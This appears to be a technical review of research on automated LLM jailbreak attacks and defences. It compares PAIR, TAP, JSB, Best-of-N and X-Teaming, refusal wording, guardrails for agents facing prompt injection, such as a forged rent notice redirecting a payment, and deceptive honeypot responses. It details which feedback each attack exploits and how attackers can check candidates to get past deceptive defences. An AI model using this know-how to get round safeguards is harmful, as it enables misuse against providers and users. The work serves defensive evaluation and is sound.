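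Tan and colleagues compared JSB with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds a library of strategies and reuses them. They allowed each attack 10 calls to the target for each of 100 harmful requests, and used a separate classifier to determine which final results counted.

| Target | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | TAP | JSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models (average) | 58.8% | 59.6% | 72.6% | 84.4% |
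| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 44% | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 22% | 62% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 4% | 15% | 19% |

JSB did best on every target, but it beat TAP by only four requests in 100 on both Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5, and either gap could easily be due to chance. The open models date from 2023 and 2024, and the closed ones are all lightweight versions, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

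The effect of a larger budget depended on the target. Increasing the budget from 10 calls to 40 raised JSB's average success on the open models by only about two percentage points. On Claude Haiku 5.5, increasing it from five calls to 40 raised JSB's success rate from 14% to 31%, and TAP reached 25%. A small budget may be enough to rank attacks on a weak model, but it will make a resistant model look safer than it is.

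Tan and colleagues credit the fuller feedback for JSB's efficiency, but JSB also has its own rules for changing strategy and restarting, and the main comparisons do not separate these from the feedback. An experiment with TAP gives some reason to doubt their explanation. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced TAP's judge's ten-point score with a yes or no, the attack succeeded on 86% of requests instead of 84%, with about the same number of calls. The attacker model could still read the target's full reply, which may have made the finer score unnecessary.

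Fixed refusals should remove most of JSB's advantage, because a judge cannot find useful differences between identical replies. Tan and colleagues did not test this. They applied filters only to the final prompts and replies, after the search had finished, so the attack never had to learn from a filter's refusal.

A judge that is often wrong weakens an attack much more than one that gives coarse scores. When Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as TAP's judge, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, because the judge often mislabelled failures as jailbreaks and so ended the search after about four calls. A tester who chooses a cheaper judge to save money could therefore make almost any defence look strong. Some defenders try to cause the same mistake with deceptive responses, which are harmless replies written to look like successful jailbreaks.

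### Feedback or extra attempts?

Results on recent Claude models seem at first to show that feedback is very valuable. A red-team study from June 2026, since extended to a third model, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. It compared TAP, its example of an attack that learns from replies, with one-shot persuasion, in which an attacker model rewrites a request as a persuasive appeal and does not revise it after a refusal. Whenever the attack's own judge reported a success, five AI models checked the reply, and the researchers counted the success only if at least four agreed.

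| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The researchers also ran about 50,000 attempts on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with static obfuscation, which disguises a request in a fixed way. No more than 0.2% of these attempts succeeded. The table gives rates per request instead of per attempt, but converting to rates per request doesn't change the conclusion. Opus 4.8 had 80 confirmed failures under obfuscation, so even if each involved a different request, the rate would be only about 1%. The researchers ran PAIR on only some of the categories for these two models and did not run it on Fable 5.1, so its results are harder to compare.

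The study's conclusion that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones fits the comparison between TAP and obfuscation, but the comparison between TAP and persuasion is less clear. TAP succeeded about 12 times as often as persuasion on Fable 5, nearly three times as often on Opus 4.8, and only slightly more often on Fable 5.1. If this gap measured the value of feedback, feedback would have to help a great deal against Fable 5 and hardly at all against its successor, Fable 5.1.

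TAP also had more chances to succeed, since it could send several prompts in each of up to three rounds, while persuasion had a single round. Many of TAP's successes came before it had any feedback to use. In TAP's published design, the attacker model writes all the first-round prompts before the target replies, and the first round accounted for slightly over half of the successes on each model (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1). These shares are approximate because the totals do not match the study's confirmed counts of 393 and 685.

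Applying that share to Fable 5 suggests that TAP's first round would have succeeded on about 2.6% of requests, roughly six times the rate for persuasion. Feedback from the target cannot explain that part of the gap. The likely causes are the extra prompts and differences in what the two attacks write. Feedback may have helped in later rounds, but those rounds also gave TAP more attempts. TAP was the stronger attack on all three models, though only slightly on Fable 5.1, but the study does not show why. Separating the causes would require a comparison at equal budgets, with the target's replies hidden from the attacker model in one version.

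The study's tests left out production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, so they do not measure the success rate against the finished products. The panel saw only replies that the attack's own judge had flagged, so it could remove false successes but not recover missed ones. The researchers also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so the higher success rates against it may partly reflect a stronger attacker.

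TAP had a lower success rate against Fable 5 because Fable 5 replied to fewer prompts. Across both attacks, it gave a non-empty reply to 56% of prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that did get a reply, TAP succeeded on 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The researchers conclude that Fable 5 is not much harder to break once it engages. For someone testing a whole system, though, declining to engage still counts as a defence. The evaluator also needs to measure the false positive rate, to find out how many legitimate users receive an empty reply.

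### Matching attacks to defences

To test a less informative refusal, an evaluator could run TAP or a conversational attack alongside Best-of-N. If the refusal works by hiding information, TAP should need more queries and Best-of-N should do about as well as before. If both attacks do worse, the system is probably blocking more prompts, and the evaluator should check whether it is also blocking more legitimate ones.

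A stateful monitor, which looks for attacks across many queries and possibly many accounts, calls for a different choice of attacks. Best-of-N and probability-guided search produce the most evidence for it to detect, because both can send thousands of closely related prompts. A monitor that catches only those could still miss TAP, which often finishes in a few dozen calls. Stateless detectors, which judge each prompt or conversation on its own, also need testing with replayed prompts and one-shot persuasion, since those attacks may leave no search to detect.

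The query counts below come from the published studies and are mostly for older models, so a resistant target may take more queries. The last column lists the defence that should work against each attack, based on the signals the attack uses. These are predictions for the evaluator to test.

| Attack family | Signal needed | Typical queries per request | Defence expected to disrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
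| Replayed prompts | None | 1 for each prompt | Safety training; stateless detector |
| One-shot persuasion | None | 1 | Safety training; stateless detector |
| Best-of-N | Whether an attempt succeeded | 100 to 10,000 | Stateful monitor; deceptive responses |
| PAIR | Reply text and a score | 10 to 56 per success; limit of 90 | Fixed refusals; deceptive responses |
| TAP | Reply text and a score | 12 to 116 on average | Fixed refusals; deceptive responses |
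| JSB | Reply text and several scores | Tested with 5 to 40 | Fixed refusals; deceptive responses |
| X-Teaming | Replies throughout a conversation | Up to 70 by default | Fixed refusals; detector that reads the whole conversation |
| Probability-guided search | Token probabilities | Up to 10,000 per run | Hidden probabilities; stateful monitor |

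## Deciding what a refusal should say

An explanatory refusal, which says why the system blocked a request or how to change it, can help a legitimate user decide whether to rephrase the request, look elsewhere or give up. It can also help an attacker decide what to change in the next prompt. A fixed refusal, which never varies, gives both of them little help. It ought to slow down attacks that learn from refusals, such as PAIR and TAP, but there is surprisingly little direct evidence that it does. There is rather more evidence about its drawbacks for other users.

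### What legitimate users lose

People dislike being refused without a reason. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine a harmless or harmful motive for a request and then rate the reply. The reply was a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of safer information, a vague partial answer or a full answer. Participants rated bare refusals lowest, especially on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again. Reasons and offers of safer information reduced the negative reaction somewhat, and partial answers reduced it by more than half. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier research that also found brief denials more frustrating than informative ones.

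No kind of refusal satisfied people as much as a full answer, even among those imagining a harmful motive. Satisfaction scores are therefore a poor guide to what a system should refuse, but are still useful for comparing ways of refusing.

An explanation may stop helping once refusals become common. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with an assistant that refused none, two or four of them. Adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when the assistant refused two questions, but only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance, when it refused four. The assistant cited missing or conflicting information, not safety, and its reasons gave users nothing to act on, so a good safety explanation might do better. Even so, a provider whose guard blocks many legitimate requests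 should probably lower the guard's false positive rate before working on the wording of refusals.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of models that refuse legitimate cybersecurity work, points out that people responding to an attack in progress have no time to rephrase prompts. It also found that models refused more often when users said they had authorisation. The researchers suggest that models may associate such statements with jailbreaks, because attackers often make them falsely. A refusal that invites users to explain their credentials could therefore lead to a second refusal for honest users, while giving attackers an easy tactic to try.

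### What a fixed refusal still reveals

A fixed refusal hides the reason for a block but not the block itself. If a system blocks a share *p* of an attacker's prompts, knowing whether it blocked the latest one gives the attacker, on average,

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is one bit when the system blocks half of the prompts, 0.47 bits when it blocks 90% and 0.08 bits when it blocks 99%. A strict system gives away little with each reply, but an attacker can send many prompts, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded using only this kind of feedback. Hiding the last bit as well would mean sending a reply that the attacker cannot recognise as a refusal, which is the idea behind deceptive responses.

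A fixed refusal also doesn't stop an attacker from trying again. An attacker using Best-of-N loses nothing when refusals are fixed, because the method doesn't use the reasons for a refusal. Making repeated attempts harder requires another measure, such as a rate limit or a monitor that suspends accounts.

Explaining a refusal can reveal more, depending on what the attacker already knows. If a system chooses among eight equally likely messages, its choice can give the attacker up to three bits of information. But an attacker asking for help with a cyberattack already knows the topic, so a message naming it mainly reveals that the guard detected the topic despite any disguise. A message that names a condition for approval is more dangerous, because the attacker learns what to supply.

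A refusal can also be helpful even if every blocked user gets the same one. A provider could send a standard page describing what the system allows, how to appeal and where to find human help. The page would reveal no more about a particular prompt than "I can't help with that", though users would not learn what was wrong with their own request.

### Training a guardrail to explain safely

*FORK* provides the most direct comparison of fixed and explanatory refusals. It concerns AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a bank account on someone's behalf. A guardrail checks each tool call and reply before it takes effect. When the guardrail rejects one, it writes a message that the agent, the user and the attacker can all read.

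In the main setting, the attacker is a third party who can rewrite both the user's messages on their way to the agent and the results that tools return. The guardrail keeps a protected copy of the user's real request.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a regular rent payment. The notice raises the rent by €100, but an attacker has added an instruction to pay a different account. The agent proposes that payment, and the guardrail rejects it. If the guardrail returns a fixed refusal, the agent abandons the whole update. An explanatory refusal might say that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, which prompts the attacker to forge the second record. A safer message says that the user's request covers the amount of the payment but not its recipient. This lets the agent correct the payment without telling the attacker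 what to forge.

The researchers ran a scenario of this kind five times with each of two guardrails, and both rejected a payment change in every run. The agent then made the right rent increase in four of the five runs with the safer style of message, but in none with a fixed refusal.

The guardrail is a language model that follows written instructions. It decides whether to allow an action before it writes any message, so the guidance on messages should not affect the decision. The instructions require each message to describe a problem that the reader can check, without revealing how the guardrail detected it. They also forbid suggesting any step that a person could complete just by making a claim, such as saying they have permission.

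Training adds more detailed guidance to these instructions and leaves the model's weights alone. The researchers used 65 pairs of tasks, each with a legitimate goal and a harmful one in the same simulated setting. Training works as follows:

1. An attacker model makes five attempts at the harmful goal. It reads every refusal message and carries what it has learned into the next attempt.
2. A program checks the simulated environment to see whether the harmful goal or the legitimate task actually took effect.
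3. Another model compares the successes with the failures, looking for decisions that were too lax or too strict and for messages that helped the attacker.
4. The system revises the guardrail's guidance. In alternate rounds it revises the attacker's guidance instead, so the guardrail keeps facing new attacks.

Some of the resulting guidance would also make sense for a chat product. When a decision depends on a confidential list, such as approved payment destinations, the guardrail may say that the requested destination is not on the list. It should not confirm or deny any others, because a series of denials could reveal the list even though no single message does.

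### What the messages changed

To find out how much the messages mattered, the researchers compared versions of the guardrail on 474 scenarios in which the attacker reads every message. The attacker had five tries at each scenario and needed to succeed only once. They also used AgentDojo, an existing benchmark whose attacks were written in advance, so its attacker reads no messages. The agent was Qwen3-Next-80B in every test. ASR here means the share of harmful goals that took effect.

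| Guardrail | ASR when the attacker reads messages | Legitimate tasks completed under that attack | ASR on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 32.7% |
| Untrained, fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% | 1.2% |
| Untrained, explanatory refusal | 39.3% | 60.1% | 2.7% |
| Trained with an attacker that cannot read messages | 39.5% | 61.9% | 3.2% |
| Fully trained | 31.1% | 68.4% | 1.1% |

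Untrained explanations did more harm than good. They raised ASR by nine percentage points over the fixed refusal, while the agent completed only 1.5 points more of the legitimate tasks. With 474 scenarios, a nine-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The untrained guardrail already had instructions not to reveal too much, so instructions alone were evidently not enough.

The attacker's reading of the messages may not have caused the whole rise. On AgentDojo, where the attacker reads nothing, explanations still raised ASR from 1.2% to 2.7%. The agent also reads the messages, and may respond to an explanation by proposing the harmful action in a form that the guardrail allows. Asking the guardrail to write an explanation may also have changed some of its decisions. The ablation did not test showing the explanations to the agent while giving the attacker a fixed refusal, which could have separated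 these causes. The version trained without readable messages does not separate them either, because it hid the messages from the attacker only during training.

The fully trained guardrail's ASR was within 0.8 points of the fixed refusal's, and the agent completed 9.8 points more of the legitimate tasks. The small difference in ASR does not prove that the messages are harmless, since a simple calculation for two groups of 474 gives a margin of error of about six points either way. The researchers also trained each version only once, so another run might produce better or worse guidance, though this doesn't affect the comparison between the two untrained guardrails.

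Training changed the guardrail's decisions as well as its messages, but a second experiment better isolates the effect of the messages. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, kept the trained guidance on decisions and changed only what the guardrail wrote after a rejection. Replacing the fixed refusal with trained messages raised the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack from 60.1% to 86.1%, while ASR went from 22.6% to 22.1%. This is the paper's best evidence that a refusal can be informative without helping the attacker much. But the experiment did not test untrained explanations, so a more capable guardrail model might have written safe ones without the training.

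These results may not apply to chat jailbreaks. The guardrail could compare each action with a request from an honest user, and its most useful messages reminded the agent of that request. In a chat jailbreak the attacker makes the request, so there may be no legitimate part of the task to recover. The researchers did test the trained guardrail against malicious users, and it had a lower ASR than the other guardrails they tested, but they did not compare different kinds of message in that setting. The results are a good reason to test explanatory refusals in a chat product before using them, but they are a weak basis for predicting how much harm those refusals would do.

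### The claim that refusals train the attacker

In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about jailbreaks specifically, that ordinary refusals teach attackers how to succeed. This is part of their case for ProAct, a defence that sends deceptive responses. They argue that a filter that correctly refuses early prompts "acts as a high-quality verifier for the attacker".

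Their evidence is a run of PAIR against an input filter, with 100 samples and five steps. The first row below gives the cumulative success rate they report. The second gives the calculated rate for a hypothetical attack that learns nothing and has a 1% chance of success at each step, counting only runs that succeed within five steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
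| Reported for PAIR | 12% | 26% | 36% | 80% | 100% |
| No learning, successful runs only | 20% | 41% | 61% | 80% | 100% |

According to its caption, their table covers successful PAIR attacks. If so, the figures had to reach 100% by the last step, whatever the attacker learned. The imaginary attack also reaches 100%, although about 95% of its runs fail and are not counted. For the same reason, the 12% at step 1 shows that 88% of the attacks that eventually worked needed more than one step. It does not support the paper's claim that the filter stopped 88% of first prompts.

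Forty-four of the 100 reported successes came at step 4 and only 10 at step 3, a pattern that a constant chance of success would not produce. Later prompts may therefore have been better than earlier ones. But PAIR's attacker model also receives its own earlier prompts and their scores, and it might have written more elaborate prompts after any failure, whatever the refusal said. Zhao and colleagues did not run the attack without feedback, so their figures cannot show that refusals made the difference. Chao and colleagues found a different pattern, with most successes coming on the first or second prompt.

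None of this shows that ProAct fails as a defence. A deceptive response could end a search early even if refusals teach attackers nothing.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether the wording of refusals helps an attacker, an evaluator would run the same attack on the same target, with the same harmful requests and query budget, and change only the refusals that the attacker reads. Three versions are needed:

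- **Real refusals.** The attacker reads exactly what the target wrote.
- **Fixed refusals.** The software replaces every refusal with one standard sentence.
- **Shuffled refusals.** The software replaces each refusal with a real one that the target gave to a different prompt on a similar topic.

Replacing real refusals with a fixed one removes information about the prompt and also gives the attacker model the same text to work from every time. Shuffled refusals separate these two effects because they keep the variety but break the link with the prompt. If real refusals lead to more jailbreaks than shuffled ones, the attacker is learning from the information real refusals contain about its prompts. If real and shuffled refusals lead to equally many jailbreaks, and both lead to more than fixed ones, varied text is probably just helping the attacker model vary its prompts. Shuffled refusals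 could also lead to the fewest jailbreaks, by misleading the attacker.

Replies that are not refusals must reach the attacker unchanged in all three versions, or the attacker could fail to detect a successful jailbreak. The judge must score the replacement text instead of the original refusal, because a score based on the original would give the attacker the information that the experiment is meant to remove. In a conversational attack, the target's conversation history should keep its real refusals, so that only the attacker's copy differs. A fourth version, in which the attacker model writes all its prompts in advance, would show how much the attacker still gains from learning whether each prompt was blocked.

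No published study appears to have made this comparison. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR with different attacker models, instructions and search lengths, but did not withhold the target's replies. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) found that feedback steered its attacker model towards better prompts. But that feedback came from comparing numerical losses for different prompts, so the result is little help in deciding how to word a refusal.

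The closest experiment is in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that decide whether to let a message through. These included JEV, a commercial safety model that returns probabilities instead of text, and GPT-6 Astra acting as a judge. Li and colleagues ran the same automated search twice on each, with up to eight queries for each of 50 blocked requests. One run used the judge's probabilities, and the other used only the resulting action.

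| Judge | Successes with probabilities | Successes with the action only |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 5 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

More detailed feedback did not noticeably raise the number of successes, but successful searches on JEV took a median of four queries with probabilities and six without. With 50 requests in each run, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more. The search also had only nine phrases to choose from, which left little room for better feedback to help. Even the less detailed feedback was richer than a fixed refusal, because the system had four possible actions, including sending a message for human review. Neither run involved refusal text, so the effect of wording remains untested.

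A proper test would need to be larger, with roughly 430 requests in each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ASR from 30% to 39%, the size of the effect that untrained explanations had on agents. Using the same requests in all three versions could reduce that number. The evaluator should also plot ASR against the number of queries to see whether the defence stops attacks or only delays them.

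For now, a fixed refusal is the safer default where a successful jailbreak could do serious harm. The provider can make it less frustrating by adding the same general guidance every time. Where the potential harm is lower and the guard often blocks legitimate users, explanations may be worth the risk. A provider considering them can at least compare real and fixed refusals on its own system, and should measure both how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate users finish their task.

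## Returning replies that falsely signal success

A deceptive response hides from the attacker that a prompt has failed, which a fixed refusal would reveal. If the attacker's judge accepts the response as a successful jailbreak, the search ends early, and the attacker is left with a harmless reply and a prompt that doesn't work. TAP's searches ended early in much the same way when Mehrotra and colleagues gave it a weak judge. Deceptive responses are meant to make good judges fail too.

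### How ProAct works

ProAct, the defence that Zhao and colleagues propose, adds three language-model components to the target:

1. A refusal monitor reads the target's reply. An answer goes to the user unchanged. After a refusal, the monitor passes on a short summary of the request.
2. A response writer turns the summary into a deceptive response. It works from the summary instead of the original prompt, to reduce the risk of writing something harmful.
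3. A surrogate judge stands in for the attacker's judge, which the defender cannot see. If it finds the response unconvincing, it explains why and the writer tries again. The user receives the first version that passes, or the last one if the writer runs out of attempts.

The aim can be written as a formula. Let *T(p)* be the system's reply to an attack prompt *p*. Let *S<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if the attacker's judge counts the reply as a jailbreak, and let *S<sub>g</sub>* be 1 if the reply is really harmful. ProAct tries to maximise the average, over the attacker's prompts, of

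$$S_j(T(p))\,\bigl(1-S_g(T(p))\bigr)$$

The product is 1 only when the judge classifies a harmless reply as a jailbreak. It is 0 for an ordinary refusal, which the judge doesn't classify as a jailbreak, and for a real jailbreak, which is harmful.

The surrogate judge tests only whether a reply looks harmful. The writer has instructions to keep its replies harmless, but no component checks that they are, and the surrogate's feedback keeps pushing it towards replies that look more harmful.

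Many of the deceptive responses contain strings of emoji or code that supposedly hide the requested instructions. Zhao and colleagues gave 100 deceptive responses to a separate judge that scores compliance from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.80 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 4.52 with GPT-5, so the more capable model was nearly as easy to fool. A judge that tried to decode the text before scoring it might do better.

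### Results by attack

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with requests from four benchmarks. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, X-Teaming and DAGR, another automated search that sends single prompts. The first two columns of results are for 100 HarmBench requests, and the last is the average across all the models and benchmarks.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
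| PAIR | 57% to 3% | 1% to 0% | 34% to 1% |
| TAP | 59% to 2% | 1% to 0% | 42% to 4% |
| DAGR | 92% to 26% | 32% to 3% | 78% to 21% |
| X-Teaming | 100% to 52% | 54% to 29% | 85% to 42% |

ProAct nearly eliminated reported successes for PAIR and TAP but only halved them for X-Teaming. Its basic form can act only after the target refuses, and a conversation that approaches a harmful request gradually may never cause a refusal. On one benchmark, X-Teaming's success rate against Llama 3 8B fell only from 79% to 69%.

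Other safeguards can also trigger ProAct. The researchers argue that a filter connected to ProAct may need to catch only one dangerous prompt in a search, whereas an ordinary filter has to catch them all. Some results fit this argument. On GPT-4.1-mini, adding ProAct to an output filter cut X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench from 14% to 1%. But against DAGR, adding ProAct to the filter cut the success rate only from 46% to 39%, which was worse than the 31% for ProAct alone.

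Most of these tests used 50 or 100 requests. In a larger test with 3,817 requests to GPT-OSS-20B, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 89% to 30%. It had fallen from 89% to 11% in the smaller test on the same benchmark, so the averages in the table may somewhat overstate the defence's effect.

Zhao and colleagues report that 69% of successful defences on that benchmark happened because a fooled judge stopped the search, although the figures in their table average about 74%. The share was 79% to 95% for X-Teaming, depending on the model, and 29% to 56% for DAGR. The target's ordinary safety training accounted for the other successful defences.

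### Apparent and real successes

The attack success rates for ProAct come from the attack frameworks' own reports. Unadjusted, those reports would make ProAct look very ineffective, because they count a jailbreak every time a judge is fooled. The researchers must have reclassified these cases as failures, but they don't say how, or whether anyone checked the remaining successes. If some of those were also deceptive responses, ProAct did better than the table shows.

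Early stopping is a bigger problem because nobody knows whether a stopped search would have found a real jailbreak with the rest of its query budget. The low rates therefore apply to an attacker who accepts the first apparent success without checking it.

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, show more clearly which successes were real. They put a guard, Llama Guard 3, in front of two vulnerable models. When the guard flagged a reply, the system replaced it with a refusal or a deceptive response. The deceptive response had a cooperative opening, a harmless passage built from the request's words, and a follow-up question.

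The researchers ran each attack on 50 harmful requests. Whenever the attacker's judge marked a reply as a success, they checked whether it was one of their own deceptive responses. Two other AI models classified the remaining claimed successes, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. The table shows claimed successes followed by real ones. The GPTFuzz attack repeatedly alters prompt templates.

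| Attack | Target | With refusals | With deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-13B | 8 claimed, 5 real | 43 claimed, 0 real |
| PAIR | Llama 3 8B with refusals suppressed | 12 claimed, 5 real | 47 claimed, 0 real |
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna-13B | 23 claimed, 10 real | 48 claimed, 0 real |
| GPTFuzz | Llama 3 8B with refusals suppressed | 22 claimed, 10 real | 48 claimed, 1 real |

Deceptive responses stopped PAIR from finding any real jailbreaks, even though it reported success about four or five times as often. This is good evidence that the method works against standard attack software, at least with weak targets.

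The searches were also much shorter against deceptive responses than against refusals. PAIR averaged 16 to 20 rounds instead of 41 to 45, and GPTFuzz took fewer than seven instead of at least 34. An evaluator who wants to know what a persistent attacker would achieve should let the search continue to its full budget after each false success.

### When the attacker keeps checking

Soosahabi and Namsani also calculate how much protection remains if the attacker can check a limited number of apparent successes. They assume the worst case, in which every prompt would jailbreak the model without the guard. For each prompt, let *a* be the chance that a real jailbreak gets past the guard and the attacker's judge accepts it. Let *d* be the chance that the guard sends a deceptive response and the judge accepts that.

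A share *a*/(*a* + *d*) of apparent successes is then real. If the attacker can search for as long as it likes but check only *K* candidates, its chance of finding a real jailbreak is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{d}{a+d}\right)^K$$

With ordinary refusals, *d* is zero, so every response the judge accepts in this worst case is a real jailbreak, and a long enough search will almost certainly succeed. Searching for longer doesn't guarantee success when the model gives deceptive responses, but more checking still helps the attacker.

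The size of the effect depends on how well the attacker's judge can tell real jailbreaks from imitations. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 1,000 genuinely harmful replies and 1,000 imitations, called honeypots, using several standard judges and one instructed to look for honeypots. The table combines two of the paper's results with a hypothetical guard that misses 5% of harmful replies.

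| Attacker's judge | Harmful replies accepted | Honeypots accepted | Success with 1 check | With 10 checks | With 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 96.2% | 90.6% | 5% | 42% | 93% |
| Judge told to look for honeypots | 78.2% | 36.1% | 10% | 66% | Over 99% |

The protection is strong against an attacker who can check only one candidate but weak against one who can check 50. Soosahabi and Namsani point out that a stricter judge also rejects some real jailbreaks. In this example the attacker still benefits from using one, because it cuts the number of candidates to check from 19 to 10, although it raises the average number of queries per confirmed jailbreak from 21 to 26.

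How hard it is to check an answer depends on the request. Someone who asks for an insulting article can see at once whether they received one, and someone who asks for a program can run it. A wrong step in a laboratory procedure may take weeks and special equipment to discover. Deceptive responses should therefore work best against requests whose answers are hard to check.

*Fool's Gold*, by Russinovich (2026), tests a defence for models with public weights, which anyone can edit to remove refusals. Russinovich trained eight models to give fluent but wrong answers to dangerous chemical and biological questions after such an edit. In the seven that met the study's criteria, 51% to 90% of answers contained an error that a judge considered fatal to the procedure. The paper also measures what an attacker can recover by sampling repeatedly.

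An attacker who drew 64 answers to each question and combined the points on which the answers agreed could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of tested questions on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. If the attacker could also check each detail perfectly, the figure for Qwen3-14B rose to 41.7%. The defence does not activate during ordinary jailbreaks, so these figures don't apply directly to ProAct. But they show that frequent wrong answers may offer little protection if an attacker can compare many of them.

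### Keeping the attacker talking

ProAct is designed to end the attacker's search, whereas honeypots in computer security are usually meant to prolong it. A traditional honeypot is a fake server or file that wastes an intruder's time and records what they do. Two defences apply this idea to jailbreak conversations.

The first is *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which uses four language-model agents. The Threat Interceptor stalls with slow, vague replies, while the Misdirection Controller gives plausible but useless answers that suggest progress. The Forensic Tracker records the attacker's tactics, and the System Harmonizer coordinates the other three.

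Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on four models with 100 prepared jailbreak conversations, each 3 to 10 turns long. They report that it cut average ASR by 44% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% on GPT-4, compared with the best of four other defences. Their results for individual kinds of attack do not match those averages. Adding up the individual results gives these numbers of successful conversations out of 100.

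| Model | HoneyTrap | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 |

The differences on the two GPT models could easily be chance. HoneyTrap has a clearer advantage on the other two.

The researchers also report that HoneyTrap misled the attacker in 53 to 67 of the 100 conversations, compared with no more than 30 for any other defence. AI judges scored each reply for harmfulness, and a particular low score counted as misleading. Because the attack conversations came from a prepared set, the result is weak evidence about whether a real attacker would believe the replies or keep going. A second experiment, which the researchers call adaptive, used specially written single prompts, so it did not test this either. HoneyTrap also adds 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to each exchange, partly on purpose, but this delay would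 barely slow software that runs many searches at once.

*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) uses bait to find out what a user wants. A response filter rewrites the main model's reply to remove usable harmful detail. A second model then adds a follow-up question whose answer might reveal malicious intent. The system can gather evidence over several turns before deciding whether the conversation is an attack.

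In a test on GPT-4o that Wu and colleagues call preliminary, this system defended successfully in 98.05% of cases, compared with 19.96% for the model's own safeguards. The test contained no legitimate conversations, so a system that blocked everybody would have scored 100%. The basic idea may still suit uncertain cases better than ProAct does, because a follow-up question harms an honest user much less than a fabricated answer does.

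### Training a model to fail less harmfully

Simko and colleagues use honeypots during training instead of sending them in place of refusals. These honeypots sound harmful and stay on topic but contain invented or nonsensical steps. The researchers still want the model to refuse harmful requests, but to produce something useless if an attack gets through.

The training penalises both harmful answers and honeypots, then adds a preference for honeypots over harmful answers. Let *s(y)* be the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of an answer *y*. For a honeypot *y<sub>hp</sub>* and a harmful answer *y<sub>h</sub>* to the same request, the preference part of the training minimises

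$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[s(y_{hp})-s(y_h)-m]\bigr)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin *m* sets how much more likely the honeypot should be than the harmful answer, and β controls how sharply the loss changes around that margin. The loss falls as the honeypot becomes relatively more likely.

The researchers added this training to two existing defences, thresholding and circuit breaking. Thresholding directly lowers the probability of harmful answers, while circuit breaking disrupts the internal activity that leads to them. They then trained an attacker model against each defended target by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a judge scored the target's reply as harmful. This is a much tougher test than prepared conversations, because the attacker can adjust to what the defended model does.

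The table shows success rates without and with honeypot training. The first column of results averages the rates from four judges, and the second uses only the judge told to look for honeypots.

| Model and defence | Average of four judges | Judge told to look for honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, thresholding | 78.6% to 59.9% | 58.1% to 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 47.4% to 54.6% | 12.7% to 20.0% |
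| Qwen3 8B, thresholding | 74.0% to 53.0% | 59.5% to 39.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, circuit breaking | 72.8% to 55.1% | 44.4% to 8.3% |

Honeypot training helped in three cases and made the fourth worse. The researchers had chosen its settings using a different attack, and they think these were too strong for the fourth case.

Six AI safety researchers rated how useful Qwen3 8B's replies were to an attacker on a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings support the improvement. Usefulness fell from 2.43 to 1.71 with thresholding and from 1.95 to 0.84 with circuit breaking. With circuit breaking, the share of refusals also rose from 25% to 57%, so part of the gain came from refusing more often.

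The test still favoured the defence, because the attacker's reward came from StrongREJECT, a standard judge that flagged 84.3% of the honeypots in the training set as harmful. The attacker could therefore earn a reward for getting nonsense replies, and it stopped after at most five apparent successes. An attacker rewarded for usable answers might have found more real jailbreaks.

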